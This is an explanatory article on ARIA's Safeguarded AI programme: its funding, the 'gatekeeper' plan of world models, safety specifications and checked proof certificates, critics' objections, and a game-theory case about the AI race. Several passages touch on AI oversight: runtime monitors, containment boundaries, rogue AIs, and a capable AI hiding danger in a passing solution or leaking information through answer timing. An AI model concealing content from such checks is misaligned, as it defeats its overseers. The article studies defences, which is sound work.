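# ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme: public funding for one designed approach to AI safety

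## ARIA, its programme directors and the idea of AI with mathematical guarantees

Safeguarded AI is a research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds science and engineering in the United Kingdom. ARIA launched the programme in April 2024 with £59 million and plans to end it in late 2027. The programme grew out of a proposal that no one should put an advanced AI system in charge of something like a power grid without a mathematical proof that the risk of serious harm stays below an agreed limit. When the programme began, the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI, came with no such proof, and many researchers doubted that anyone could produce one.

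David Dalrymple, a software engineer who goes by "davidad", wrote that proposal and became the programme's first director. ARIA gave him the money and the authority to design the research, pick the teams and change the programme's direction. Few public research funders give one person that much money and authority. ARIA does so following an American model.

### An agency on the American pattern

According to the explanatory notes to the *Advanced Research And Invention Agency Act 2022* (2022), the government announced its plan for a new kind of research funder in December 2019 and committed £800 million to it in the Budget of March 2020. Parliament passed the Act in 2022. ARIA's first published accounts begin on 25 January 2023.

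The UK government's policy statement *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (2021), which accompanied the bill, gives its reasons for creating the agency. Researchers had complained that layers of approval and review slowed them down and made them cautious. Ordinary government budgeting made this worse because it requires objectives and economic benefits to be fixed in advance, which nobody can honestly do for research that may not work. The government had also seen, through its Vaccines Taskforce, what quick decisions could achieve during the pandemic. It therefore placed ARIA outside UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for public research funding, and gave it unusual legal freedoms.

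ARIA was modelled on the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which the United States created after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. DARPA funded ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and a precursor of GPS. Its program managers "conceive, plan, and oversee" its research (DARPA, *Structured for innovation*), and ARIA copied that role. The policy statement describes people who come for three to five years, each to run one programme built around their own scientific or technological vision, with the power to start and stop projects as evidence comes in. When MPs examined the bill in April 2021, Chi Onwurah asked how such an agency could keep money from going to its managers' friends. One witness, Professor Azoulay, answered in part that managers at DARPA and its energy counterpart, ARPA-E, have a fixed end date (transcript on Parallel Parliament, 2021).

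ARIA also adopted DARPA's tolerance of failure. The government wrote that it expected most programmes to miss their aims, and that the few successes would justify the rest. Unlike DARPA, which serves the US Department of Defense, ARIA has no single customer, and ministers do not choose its topics.

ARIA's budget has grown well past the first £800 million. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) allotted it £184 million for 2025/26, rising to £400 million in 2029/30, with a total of £1.22 billion over the four years from 2026/27. That total is about 3% of the £38.6 billion planned for UKRI over the same years. Safeguarded AI's £59 million over four years is less than the £66 million that the AI Security Institute, the government's body for testing frontier models, received for 2025/26 alone.

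ARIA's spending started slowly but rose from £30.7 million in 2024–25 to £152.3 million in 2025–26, according to its *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026). By March 2026 the agency had 86 staff and 15 programmes.

### From a director's idea to funded teams

ARIA begins by hiring a programme director (a "programme manager" in the 2021 policy statement), who first describes an "opportunity space", a broad area of research in which one or more programmes might grow. *Trust Everything, Everywhere*, ARIA's description of one such space, lists three tests: the area should be important if the underlying idea turns out to be true, it should be under-explored relative to its potential, and new people or money should be able to make a difference to it.

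Within that space, the director writes a programme thesis, a public document that sets out the programme's central bet and how the work is divided. ARIA publishes an early version and asks for criticism. A thesis leads to funding "in most cases", according to the notice at the front of *Scaling Trust*, the thesis for another ARIA programme. The director then issues calls for proposals, each for a defined piece of the work, and selects from the applicants. ARIA calls the researchers and teams it funds "creators".

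In the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) reported that readers of the first version had worried about whether the ideas would apply to anything real. In response, he moved the call for applications from last to second, so that teams who knew power grids or clinical trials could tell the mathematicians what they needed.

The director's job continues after the money is paid out. In 2025–26 ARIA spent about £32 million less than its authorised limit. Its annual report presents this as part of how the agency works, since it moves money during the year as projects grow, change or stop, and does not try to use up its allowance.

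This is a form of directed funding, in which the funder designs the research agenda and recruits people to carry it out. The policy statement gives an invented example. An industrial engineer brings ARIA an idea for a flying personal transport device. Within weeks she has £50,000 to develop a three-month proposal. ARIA then employs her and gives her £20 million over five years. She commissions lightweight materials from universities in Glasgow, Oxford and Massachusetts, pays for fuel engineering, and hires consultants to study the transport market of 2050. Every project must contribute to the flying device. Each decision needs two approvals, and she can end any project when the evidence no longer supports it.

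In responsive funding, by contrast, researchers propose their own agendas and the funder chooses among them. For example, a chemist might send one of the research councils within UKRI a proposal to study a reaction that puzzles her. The council can reject the proposal, but it doesn't choose her question, and her project need not fit with anyone else's. Much of the work funded this way falls under what UKRI calls "curiosity-driven, foundational research", one of three headings under which the government now plans its research spending.

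In practice the two overlap. In the theory part of Safeguarded AI, Dalrymple set the overall goal and offered a list of starting problems, but he also welcomed related problems that applicants proposed, and he expected teams to change direction every few months.

### Dalrymple and the limits of testing

Before ARIA, Dalrymple had co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and worked as a senior software engineer at Twitter. He had also spent years working on how mathematics could make AI trustworthy. In December 2022 he published a plan, "An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI", on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Under the plan, people and AI systems would build a formal model of the world, people would state which outcomes in it were unacceptable, and an AI system would go into use only after it had been checked against both the model and those limits.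 The ARIA thesis follows the same outline.

Dalrymple's argument starts with a criticism of two standard methods developers use to check their models. In an evaluation, or "eval", the tester puts a fixed set of questions to a model, samples its answers and estimates how often they are unsafe. The developer releases the model if the rate is low enough. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke the worst output they can, and the developer releases the model if they fail to provoke anything unsafe.

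Both methods can reveal a danger, but neither can show that there is none. Around 1970, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about testing ordinary software. Dalrymple argues that this limitation is especially serious for frontier models. Users can phrase a request in endlessly many ways that no tester tried. They can also build software, called "scaffolding", that calls the model repeatedly and feeds its answers back in, which multiplies the conditions a test would have to cover. Red-teaming also takes up the time of scarce experts, who cannot try everything either.

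If a model safely answers 3,000 questions drawn at random from some population, the tester can be fairly confident that its failure rate on that population is below 0.1%. If the true rate were 0.1%, a run that clean would happen only about 5% of the time, since 0.999^3000 is roughly 0.05. But this holds only for questions drawn in the same way. An attacker deliberately picks unusual questions, and the calculation gives no bound on how often the model will fail on those.

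What Dalrymple wanted instead is a statement of this form:

for every C in I: P(the system's behaviour leads to an unsafe outcome, given C) ≤ p

Here C is a starting condition of the environment in which the system will work, I is an infinite family of plausible starting conditions, and p is the highest risk that people have agreed to accept. An eval gives an average over a finite sample, but this statement covers every member of the family, including conditions that nobody has tried, so only a proof can establish it. Someone has to describe the family mathematically first, and the proof doesn't cover any real-world condition that the description leaves out.

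Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, shared the complaint. He had written in 2023 that current ways of training frontier AI allow no quantitative safety guarantees of any kind, as TNW's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) noted. How far testing falls short is more debatable, and Dalrymple's own claims about it varied in strength. In the thesis he wrote that existing techniques cannot be relied on "even in combination". In ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), which announced the programme, he said only that they cannot be relied on in isolation. The stronger claim makes a much better case for spending £59 million on an alternative, although the weaker one is easy to accept.

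Very few people were working on that alternative because, according to the thesis, most researchers thought such guarantees were either impossible or too slow and costly to be worth having. Dalrymple's best precedent was DARPA's HACMS programme, which had protected a small drone from hackers using formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property. (Kathleen Fisher, who created HACMS, became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026.) Dalrymple told TNW that such proofs can rule out vulnerabilities only under assumptions about what an attacker can physically do to the machine. The verified HACMS software held up against sustained attack, even on a manned helicopter, but Ammann points out in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 version of the thesis, that the effort of proving things about software has historically scaled badly as systems get larger.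 A drone's software is also far more orderly than a neural network acting in the world.

### The course of the programme

The programme launched on 11 April 2024, and TNW reported it that day. ARIA's launch article is dated 12 November 2024, but it describes the first call for proposals, which had closed in May, as still open.

- February 2024: Dalrymple published version 1.0 of the thesis.
- April 2024: ARIA launched the programme and opened the first call, worth £3.5 million, for the underlying mathematical theory. ARIA promised applicants an answer on 10 July.
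- February to April 2025: a call worth £14.2 million sought software developers to turn the theory into working tools, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025). By 10 April ARIA had also chosen nine teams for early work on applications, two of them led from Oxford, as the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced.
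- June 2025: ARIA sought a single organisation to lead the machine-learning work, with £18 million to spend. The notice in DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) bears the date 27 June.
- 28 November 2025: ARIA announced that it had cancelled that award. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier AI had advanced faster than he expected.
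- Early 2026: ARIA dropped the planned second phase of physical-world applications and turned towards cybersecurity, as it explained in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page. Teams already at work on the first phase kept their funding.
- Spring 2026: Dalrymple handed over to Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch. He had led it for almost three years, ARIA (2026) wrote on 30 April, and he stayed on as technical advisor.
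- May 2026: Ammann published version 2.0 of the thesis, which moved the £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and verification.
- During 2026: a cybersecurity call offered £20 million for projects that run in eight-week sprints, as ARIA staff described in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. By late November ARIA was backing eight projects with £22 million. A further call takes applications on a rolling basis, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* puts the awards at £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team.
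- End of 2027: the programme is due to finish. Ammann left open in the new thesis whether ARIA would issue one more call for applications before then.

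## The technical proposal: a world model, a safety specification and a checkable proof

In the first version of the programme thesis, Dalrymple proposed a "gatekeeper", a workflow that lets an AI system act only after a computer has checked a proof that the system will stay within an agreed specification. He meant it for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls or responds to physical processes, and one candidate use was balancing an electricity grid. Suppose a grid operator wants an AI system to decide, minute by minute, when large batteries should charge and discharge. Engineers call a program that makes such decisions a controller.

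### From a frontier model to a checked controller

Developers start by making several copies of an existing frontier model and training each copy further for a different job. Some copies help experts write a world model, a mathematical description of the environment in which the controller will act, including what is uncertain about it. One interviews the grid's engineers, another extracts equations from scientific papers, and others fit models to measurements. Each proposes changes to a shared store of models, as programmers do with shared code, and people review every change.

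Dalrymple wanted to limit these assistants to roughly human-level ability, because a reviewer may miss a subtle mistake that a much cleverer assistant has put into a world model. The system that searches for proofs could be strongly superhuman, since a correct checker will reject a false proof no matter how clever the system that wrote it.

Another assistant works with the people who have a stake in the outcome, such as the operator, the regulator and the households that would lose power. They discuss which risks they will accept, and the assistant turns their answers into a safety specification, a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. Dalrymple gives an example, which in slightly simpler notation reads:

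P( for some v in V: Harmed(v) in WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω), and not Harmed(v) in WorldModel(S ↦ DoNothing)(ω) ) < 10^-4

V is the set of people who might be harmed, S is the slot in the world model where a controller goes, and ω is all the random factors, such as the weather and equipment faults. For each ω, the world model runs twice, once with the AI controller in S and once with a controller that does nothing. A case counts against the AI if someone in V is harmed in the first run but not in the second. The probability of such a case must be below one in 10,000.

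Because of the comparison, harm from a storm that would have cut the power anyway doesn't count against the controller. But the result depends heavily on what "doing nothing" means. If idle batteries would black out a whole city, everyone who suffers in the blackout counts as harmed in the second run, and the controller could harm those same people without breaching the limit. In a later revision of the thesis, Dalrymple pointed to other work on quantifying harm and on regret, which compares a decision with the best one available. The formula also leaves the length of a run to be set in the world model. If one run covers a day, a risk of one in 10,000 per run adds up to about 31% over ten years.

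Once the model and the specification are ready, developers train another copy of the frontier model to be the controller. They use a form of reinforcement learning, in which the system improves by trial and error in simulation. They adapt this method to produce a network that is easy to verify, for example by making it smaller. If the verifier finds conditions under which the controller breaks the specification, developers add those conditions to the training examples. Meanwhile, a separate copy searches for a proof certificate, which is evidence that the system meets its specification. The certificate is hard to find, but a small trusted program can check it easily.

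The proof checker is a small program that is itself formally verified. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for one. If the checker accepts the certificate, the operator may deploy the controller without anyone having to trust the model that found the proof or understand the proof itself.

Two further protections work after deployment. A runtime monitor compares incoming sensor readings with the world model's predictions and raises an alarm when they diverge. A backup controller, simpler and less efficient but well understood, can take over from the main one. In one design that Dalrymple cites, the "black-box simplex architecture", the verifier must show before every action that the backup could still very likely bring the system to safety afterwards. If that check fails or runs out of time,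 the backup takes over at once, and the check at the previous step has already shown that it can very likely bring the system to safety. The verifier therefore only has to check a step or two ahead, which is much easier than proving that the main controller will behave well for years.

### One language, and two kinds of uncertainty

Different professions use different mathematics to describe the world. Dalrymple wanted to unify modelling languages including the differential equations of physics, Markov processes (which jump at random between states), Petri nets (diagrams of tasks that wait for one another) and probabilistic programs, among which he counts large language models.

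He wanted one language for all of them because hazards span several fields. In his example, a lockdown changes the pattern of demand on the power grid, and a vaccine project changes the epidemic. If the epidemic model and the grid model use incompatible mathematics, no single proof can cover the chain of causes from one to the other. The controller also has to be expressible in the language, since the specification has a slot for it.

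Dalrymple asked for a framework in which people and AI assistants could define whatever kinds of things a task needs, just as differential equations can describe both planets and circuits. He did not want a committee to write a fixed list of the kinds of things in the world. He cited Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that researchers should build in general methods for discovering the world's complexity rather than the complexity itself. Ammann kept this aim in the 2026 thesis. She compares its most ambitious form to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the basis of modern SQL databases.

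The language also has to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. An operator can use maintenance records to estimate how often a transformer fails, so the world model can give that event a probability. But no record gives the probability that a hostile state will attack a substation on a given day. This second kind is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. If a modeller invented a figure for it, the proof would rest on that figure. Dalrymple separates the two kinds for a mathematical reason, which is that some sets of possibilities come with no probabilities and no natural starting point for choosing any.

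The world model uses a set of probability distributions where choosing a single one would be a guess, and the verifier must show that the risk stays below the limit for every distribution in the set. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour the same way. The model would list what people might do without assigning probabilities, and the specification would have to hold whatever they did.

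### A certificate worked through

A toy model of the grid can show how a certificate works. Let n be the shortage of reserve power, in whole units. At each step, n rises by one with probability 1/3 and falls by one with probability 2/3. It has no lower limit, since a negative shortage is a surplus. The shortage starts at 3, and a shortage of 20 is unsafe.

Simulation is a poor way to find out how likely the system is ever to reach 20, because the event is very rare and "ever" has no end. The certificate is the function V(n) = 2^(n-20), a kind of danger score. It equals 1 at level 20 and halves with every level below that. The checker has to confirm three facts:

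- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 at the unsafe level.
- V does not grow on average from one step to the next. From level n, the average after one step is (1/3) × 2V(n) + (2/3) × V(n)/2, which equals V(n).

Suppose the system runs until it reaches 20 or a fixed number of steps has passed, whichever comes first. Since V doesn't grow on average, its average when the run stops is at most its starting value, V(3) = 2^-17. V is 1 for every run that has reached 20 and at least 0 for every other run, so the share of runs that reach 20 can't exceed 2^-17, or about 8 in a million. This is true for any fixed number of steps, so the bound holds for all time. The bound is well below a limit of one in 10,000, so the checker accepts.

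Mathematicians call a function like V a supermartingale. Dalrymple's list of useful certificates includes a version of it and a close relative, the barrier certificate. A person can guess V in this example, but an AI system would have to search for it in a real grid, which has thousands of interacting quantities.

Suppose, though, that the engineers misjudged the grid, and the shortage really rises with probability 0.45. The risk of reaching level 20 is then about 3%, more than 300 times the agreed limit. The proof contains no mistake and remains valid. It is a proof about the model, however, and the model is wrong. The risk climbs quickly as the true figure moves away from the assumed one:

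| True chance that the shortage rises at each step | Chance of ever reaching level 20 |
|---|---|
| 1/3 (as in the model) | about 8 in a million |
| 0.367 | just under 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.40 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.45 | about 3 in 100 |
| 0.50 | certain |

Treating the probability as unknown would have avoided the error. If the world model only restricts the chance of rising to at most 0.45, the function (11/9)^(n-20) passes the same three checks for every value up to 0.45, even if the value changes from step to step. But it gives a bound of 3.3%, so the operator can't show that the controller meets the limit, and the gatekeeper blocks the controller.

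A monitor could help too. When the true chance is 0.45, the runs that end in disaster take 170 steps on average to get there, and the shortage rises in about 55% of those steps, compared with the third the model predicts. That is plenty of warning, provided the backup controller can still bring the shortage down.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its levels

The gatekeeper is one of a family of approaches that Dalrymple and colleagues named "guaranteed safe AI". Their position paper has 17 authors, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. These three and Dalrymple had found at the Bletchley summit on AI safety that their research plans were very similar. The paper compares AI to bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a deeper theory of structures.

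Their definition requires a quantitative safety guarantee based on three parts. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and should err on the side of caution where possible. The safety specification should reflect risks that society has accepted, ideally after public deliberation. The verifier must show, to a stated standard, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

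The paper grades each part by how rigorous it is, with world models rated from level 0 to 5, specifications from 0 to 7 and verifiers from 0 to 10.

| Part | A low level | A middle level | A high level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1: a trained simulator whose workings nobody can read | 3: cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited | 4: models with a proof that they simplify the laws of physics without error |
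| Safety specification | 1: human judges follow their intuitions | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | 7: a complete statement of everything people might want |
| Verifier | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran for ever | 9: a proven upper limit on the probability of failure |

At level 5 there is no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees. The toy certificate reaches level 9, but that did not protect the grid from a bad world model. A high grade for one part can't make up for a low grade for another.

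The original thesis called for level 9. In the later revision, Dalrymple widened the machine-learning work to levels 7 to 9 and set a target of levels 2 to 4 for world models. Including level 7 was a real concession, because at that level the system searches for its own worst failures and its estimate of the risk becomes correct only as computing grows without limit. If it stops after a week, it may have missed a whole class of failures, and the method can't show how much it missed.

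### Whether the model matches the world

Andrew Dickson made the most detailed case against the approach in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He misread its advocates as promising failure rates of 0%, but his main argument doesn't depend on this. Agustín Martínez Suñé corrected him in a comment, explaining that the specification can itself contain probabilities and that the aim is to put a limit on the risk. Dalrymple's figure of one in 10,000 supports this correction.

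Dickson argued that proofs apply to symbols, while AI systems act in the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail, but they proved nothing about the physical landing. By one analysis he cites, perfect software would remove about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

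Biology is even harder to model. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified one. A precise model also needs precise data about the starting state, and a Google project took years to map about one-millionth of a human brain.

Nora Ammann answered Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She wrote that a model can be true without being exact. The statement that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be correct even if nobody can predict the temperature. The approach needs a "sound overapproximation", a model that allows everything the real system might do and probably more. If no behaviour in the model breaks the specification, no real behaviour does either. The grid model that allows the chance of rising to be anything up to 0.45 is an overapproximation. Using overapproximations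 also weakens Dickson's point about starting data, since a range can often replace a measurement.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, argued in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the approach moves the problem without solving it, because someone must still convince him that the world model matches the world. Commenting on Ammann's reply, he called it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible. An overapproximation has to be broad enough to include everything the real system might do but narrow enough to rule out disaster, and for a complicated system it may be impossible to write one.

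Dalrymple and colleagues offer a formula to account for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1-ε)^n. With ε at one in 1,000 and n at 1,000, that lower bound is only 37%. To keep the risk from model errors below one in 10,000 over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about one in 10 million. Establishing that figure by trials alone would take about 30 million steps without an error, which would bring back the limits of testing that Dalrymple set out to avoid.

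Engineers can do better than trials where physics limits what can happen. For example, a battery can't release more energy than it holds. Ammann's reply therefore works well for machinery but much less well for crowds or economies. She acknowledges this limit, writing that the approach suits fields that have a solid scientific understanding and no chaotic dynamics.

The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that accurate predictions alone don't make a learned world model safe, because errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates.

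Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to guard against that threat. This argument is less convincing, because the AI's own model may be one that no human could read, and the proposal depends on people auditing the model. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves see a possible trade-off between accuracy and readability when a model has to include people.

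A runtime monitor is useful even to someone who believes in the guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the world model being right and the monitor checks for signs that it isn't. Hatfield-Dodds liked the idea of a monitor but thought it would be pointless for such a person.

### Whether anyone can specify harm

Even with a perfect model of the world, developers would still have to define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues raise the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person who follows it. Developers could use a measurable stand-in for harm, but a capable system that optimises against the stand-in will tend to find cases where it doesn't match actual harm. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

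The problem appears even in pure software. A commenter on Dickson's post described a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to somebody else's database server and happens to trigger an unknown bug there. The commenter argued that it is feasible to prove a program resists attack, but that proving it threatens nothing else would require a list of all the ways the rest of the world can break.

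Ammann's answer is to write narrower specifications. A specification for a power grid can rule out certain states, such as a frequency outside set limits, without defining harm in general. If the grid has a backup controller, the specification only has to require that the grid stay recoverable. She does not think the approach suits chatbots.

A dispute about DNA shows how a safety specification can be narrowed. Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 position paper, had proposed machines for making DNA that come with a proof of safety. Dickson thought a proof about a new virus would require simulating a whole human body for years. Ammann proposed checking only whether any of the virus's proteins could get it into a human cell, and accepted that this would also block some useful gene therapies. Omohundro proposed a still narrower specification, under which the machine would make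 only sequences on a list that a biosafety board had approved.

Each step makes the proof easier but leaves more work to be done outside it. Dickson had already noted that a sequence can do harm without being a virus, and Ammann's test would miss such a sequence. Omohundro's proof would contain no biology. It would show that the machine follows the list, and the board would have to make sure the list was correct.

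Ammann also answers the worry that a very capable AI might hide something dangerous inside a solution that passes every check. She suggests also asking for a proof that the solution is the only one possible. The AI could then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit of information. A commenter pointed out that the time the AI takes to answer could also convey information. Another asked how much economically valuable work consists of problems with a single provable solution. Ammann had allowed for looser limits on how much the AI's choice of answer could convey, but nobody in the exchange offered an estimate.

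Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but about the dangers of current or near-future AI in general when arguing that it is important. He has a point, since proving a battery controller safe does not stop a chatbot from manipulating its users. Ammann argues that the narrow uses are worthwhile because secure infrastructure would limit the damage that a rogue AI or a malicious person could do.

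### Proofs about large neural networks

Hatfield-Dodds also objected that even a very small language model contains a few billion adjustable numbers, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Some tools also treat those numbers as exact, but computers round them, so he considers those tools' conclusions irrelevant to the real model.

The results of an annual contest between such tools, reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), indicate the state of the art. One benchmark uses networks that classify small images and are tiny compared with a frontier model. One tool settled many of the benchmark's cases in under 40 seconds. Most other tools failed on some of those cases, and there were a few cases that no tool settled.

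Ammann largely agrees with Hatfield-Dodds about large models, but replies that guaranteed safe AI doesn't try to prove anything about them. Omohundro makes the same point. The large model can use any method to find a solution, as long as it also provides a proof that the solution meets the specification. For example, if it wrote tomorrow's charging schedule for the batteries, the proof would cover only the schedule.

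This is a good reply, but it gives up part of the original plan. In the 2024 thesis, the training loop was supposed to turn a frontier model into a network that could itself be verified, and the proof was about that network's behaviour. By 2026, Ammann was writing that it may be infeasible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. She hoped instead to use "neural certificates", in which a second network serves the same purpose as V in the toy example. Checking a certificate is easier than finding one, though still harder than in the toy example, where one line of arithmetic covered every level at once.

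Tegmark has suggested getting rid of the network altogether. In his talk *Provably Safe AI* he described what he called a toy example, an automated method that analysed a network trained to add numbers, wrote out the network's algorithm in Python, and proved the code correct for all numbers. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a readable world model may be easier to build than a readable controller. For example, the rules of chess are far simpler than a program that plays chess well.

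A third route is to prove something about the software around the network. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes guarantees about what an AI agent can do, whatever happens inside its model, provided that every effect on the outside world passes through one verified boundary. The proof covers a mathematical model of that software, not the running code, and leaves out timing and hardware. It also can't address whether the agent lies to or manipulates people, because the boundary checks the agent's actions but not the meaning of its words.

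Some limits would remain however fast computers became. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no fixed formal system can certify every safe behaviour above a certain level of complexity, and *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) reaches a similar result for the rules that gatekeep AI agents. These theorems mean that a sound gatekeeper will reject some safe systems, not that it will approve an unsafe one. In practice, as Omohundro had argued in his reply to Dickson, nobody needs to verify every possible program, because engineers can design their systems to be verifiable.

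Robin Young, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour faces fundamental limits as well as practical ones. One of his results is that even simplified forms of a task he calls semantic self-verification are NP-complete. NP-complete problems can be very hard to solve, but a proposed solution is easy to check, and the gatekeeper relies on that difference.

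The assumptions behind an accepted proof are a more pressing concern. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) sets out four conditions for a safety proof to protect a deployed system, including a verifier that accepts only genuine proofs and a mathematical definition of safety that captures what people mean by the word. The verifier is also a program, so someone has to establish that it is reliable, which is a strong reason to keep it small.

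Dickson also asked how a buyer could know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof, with no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect. Ammann pointed to cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. Her 2026 thesis still lists this as an open problem.

### Whether it can arrive in time

Dickson accepted that AI would help to find proofs, but doubted that it would help much with writing models and specifications, which he considered harder. Human experts have spent on the order of millions of hours on physics, biology and brain mapping without coming close to what the approach requires. He saw little reason to think that adding many expert-level AI systems would change this soon. In his view, only a superintelligent AI might do so, and by then the protection would come too late.

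Ammann replied that ordinary progress would be enough. She argued that AI already helped programmers write code, and that writing formal models is similar work. She noted that success rates on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. Omohundro, answering Dickson in 2024, reported that several experts expected that by 2026 AI would prove theorems at the level of someone with a PhD.

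The optimists were right about proofs. OpenAI's models proved major mathematical results in 2026, and *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* uses one framework to analyse both those proofs and a security breach at the AI company Hugging Face. AI has also become much better at writing formal structures. Ammann cites a test in which the model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line scientific toolkit without help, a job that would have taken human engineers two to 17 weeks. Dickson's view that only superintelligence could speed up the modelling now looks too pessimistic.

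But being able to write a model in an hour doesn't make it more likely to be true. People still have to measure how often the shortage rises and decide which risks are acceptable. Ammann's own 2026 thesis comes close to Dickson's view on this point. She writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people mainly have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them. She wants AI tools that help people examine these, for instance by producing surprising cases that the current specification would allow.

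Hatfield-Dodds had attended the workshop where the position paper took shape and had turned down an offer of co-authorship. In his comment on Ammann's reply, he called the approach "vaporware" and said that a demonstration would persuade him, not more papers. Another commenter thought this unfair because the paper was less than a year old and ARIA was among the funders of projects that would test the approach.

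## The strategic argument: how a demonstration was meant to change the AI race

A gatekeeper on a power grid would protect the people who depend on that grid. Dalrymple hoped the programme's demonstrations would also help persuade competing companies and countries to agree on a slower and safer route to superhuman AI. In the original thesis, Dalrymple called this the "most aspirational theory of change".

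On this route, the rivals would use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Those systems would eventually also defend humanity against "rogue AIs" that nobody controls. Once the defences were good enough, developers could release superhuman AI agents without the restriction. Dalrymple argued that rivals could agree to this if scientists around the world accepted that the route is feasible, that the defences would work, that getting there would take less than 15 years, and that the guaranteed systems would meanwhile yield more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI.

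The programme would build at most a few controllers for things like power grids or supply chains, so it could only contribute evidence to this plan. Dalrymple put the perception in 2024 at 30 years and 3%. He expected a successful programme to move it to 13 years and 6%, and he thought the reality would be better still, at 10 years and about 17%. ARIA (2024) quoted Ilan Gur, its chief executive at the time, as saying more vaguely that a proof of concept would "materially change how we think about AI safety".

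### A race with two stable outcomes

An appendix to the thesis supports the claim with a simple piece of game theory. Two players each choose between "safe design" and "mainstream" AI. The best outcome, worth 1, is to win the race with mainstream AI that turns out to be aligned, meaning that it does what its developers want. An accident is worth 0 to both players, whoever causes it. Dalrymple then makes these assumptions:

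- The risk of an accident is 0.6% if the winner used safe design and 50% if the winner used mainstream methods.
- If both players make the same choice, each wins half the time. A player who chooses safe design against a mainstream rival wins only 5% of the time.
- The loser keeps 10% of the value if a mainstream rival wins without an accident. If a safe rival wins, the loser keeps at least 99% of what the winner gets, because Dalrymple defines safe design as a multilateral project.
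- The safe route takes T = 10 years. During those years it yields a fraction α₀ = 16.9% of the value of unconstrained AI, and afterwards it yields all of it.

To turn the last assumption into a single number, he discounts future value at 5.33% a year, the US benchmark interest rate when he was writing:

α = α₀(1 − γ^T) + γ^T, where γ = 1/1.0533

Here α is the share of mainstream AI's total value that a safe winner still gets. At this rate, the first ten years account for about 40.5% of the present value of a steady, endless income, and later years for the other 59.5%. The safe winner gets 16.9% of the first part and all of the second, so α is 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595, or about 0.66.

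The four possible payoffs follow:

- Both choose safety: an accident is very unlikely, and the winner and loser do almost equally well. The payoff is 0.994 × (0.663 + 0.657)/2 = 0.656.
- A player chooses safety alone: it wins 5% of the time. Otherwise the mainstream rival wins, half of those wins end in an accident, and the loser keeps a tenth of the value from the rest. The payoff is 0.033 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.080.
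- A player chooses mainstream alone: it wins 95% of the time, but has an accident in half of those cases. The payoff is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.033 = 0.508.
- Both choose mainstream: each has an equal chance of winning, and half the races end in an accident. The payoff is 0.5 × (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.275.

| A player's payoff | Rival chooses safe design | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
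| Player chooses mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

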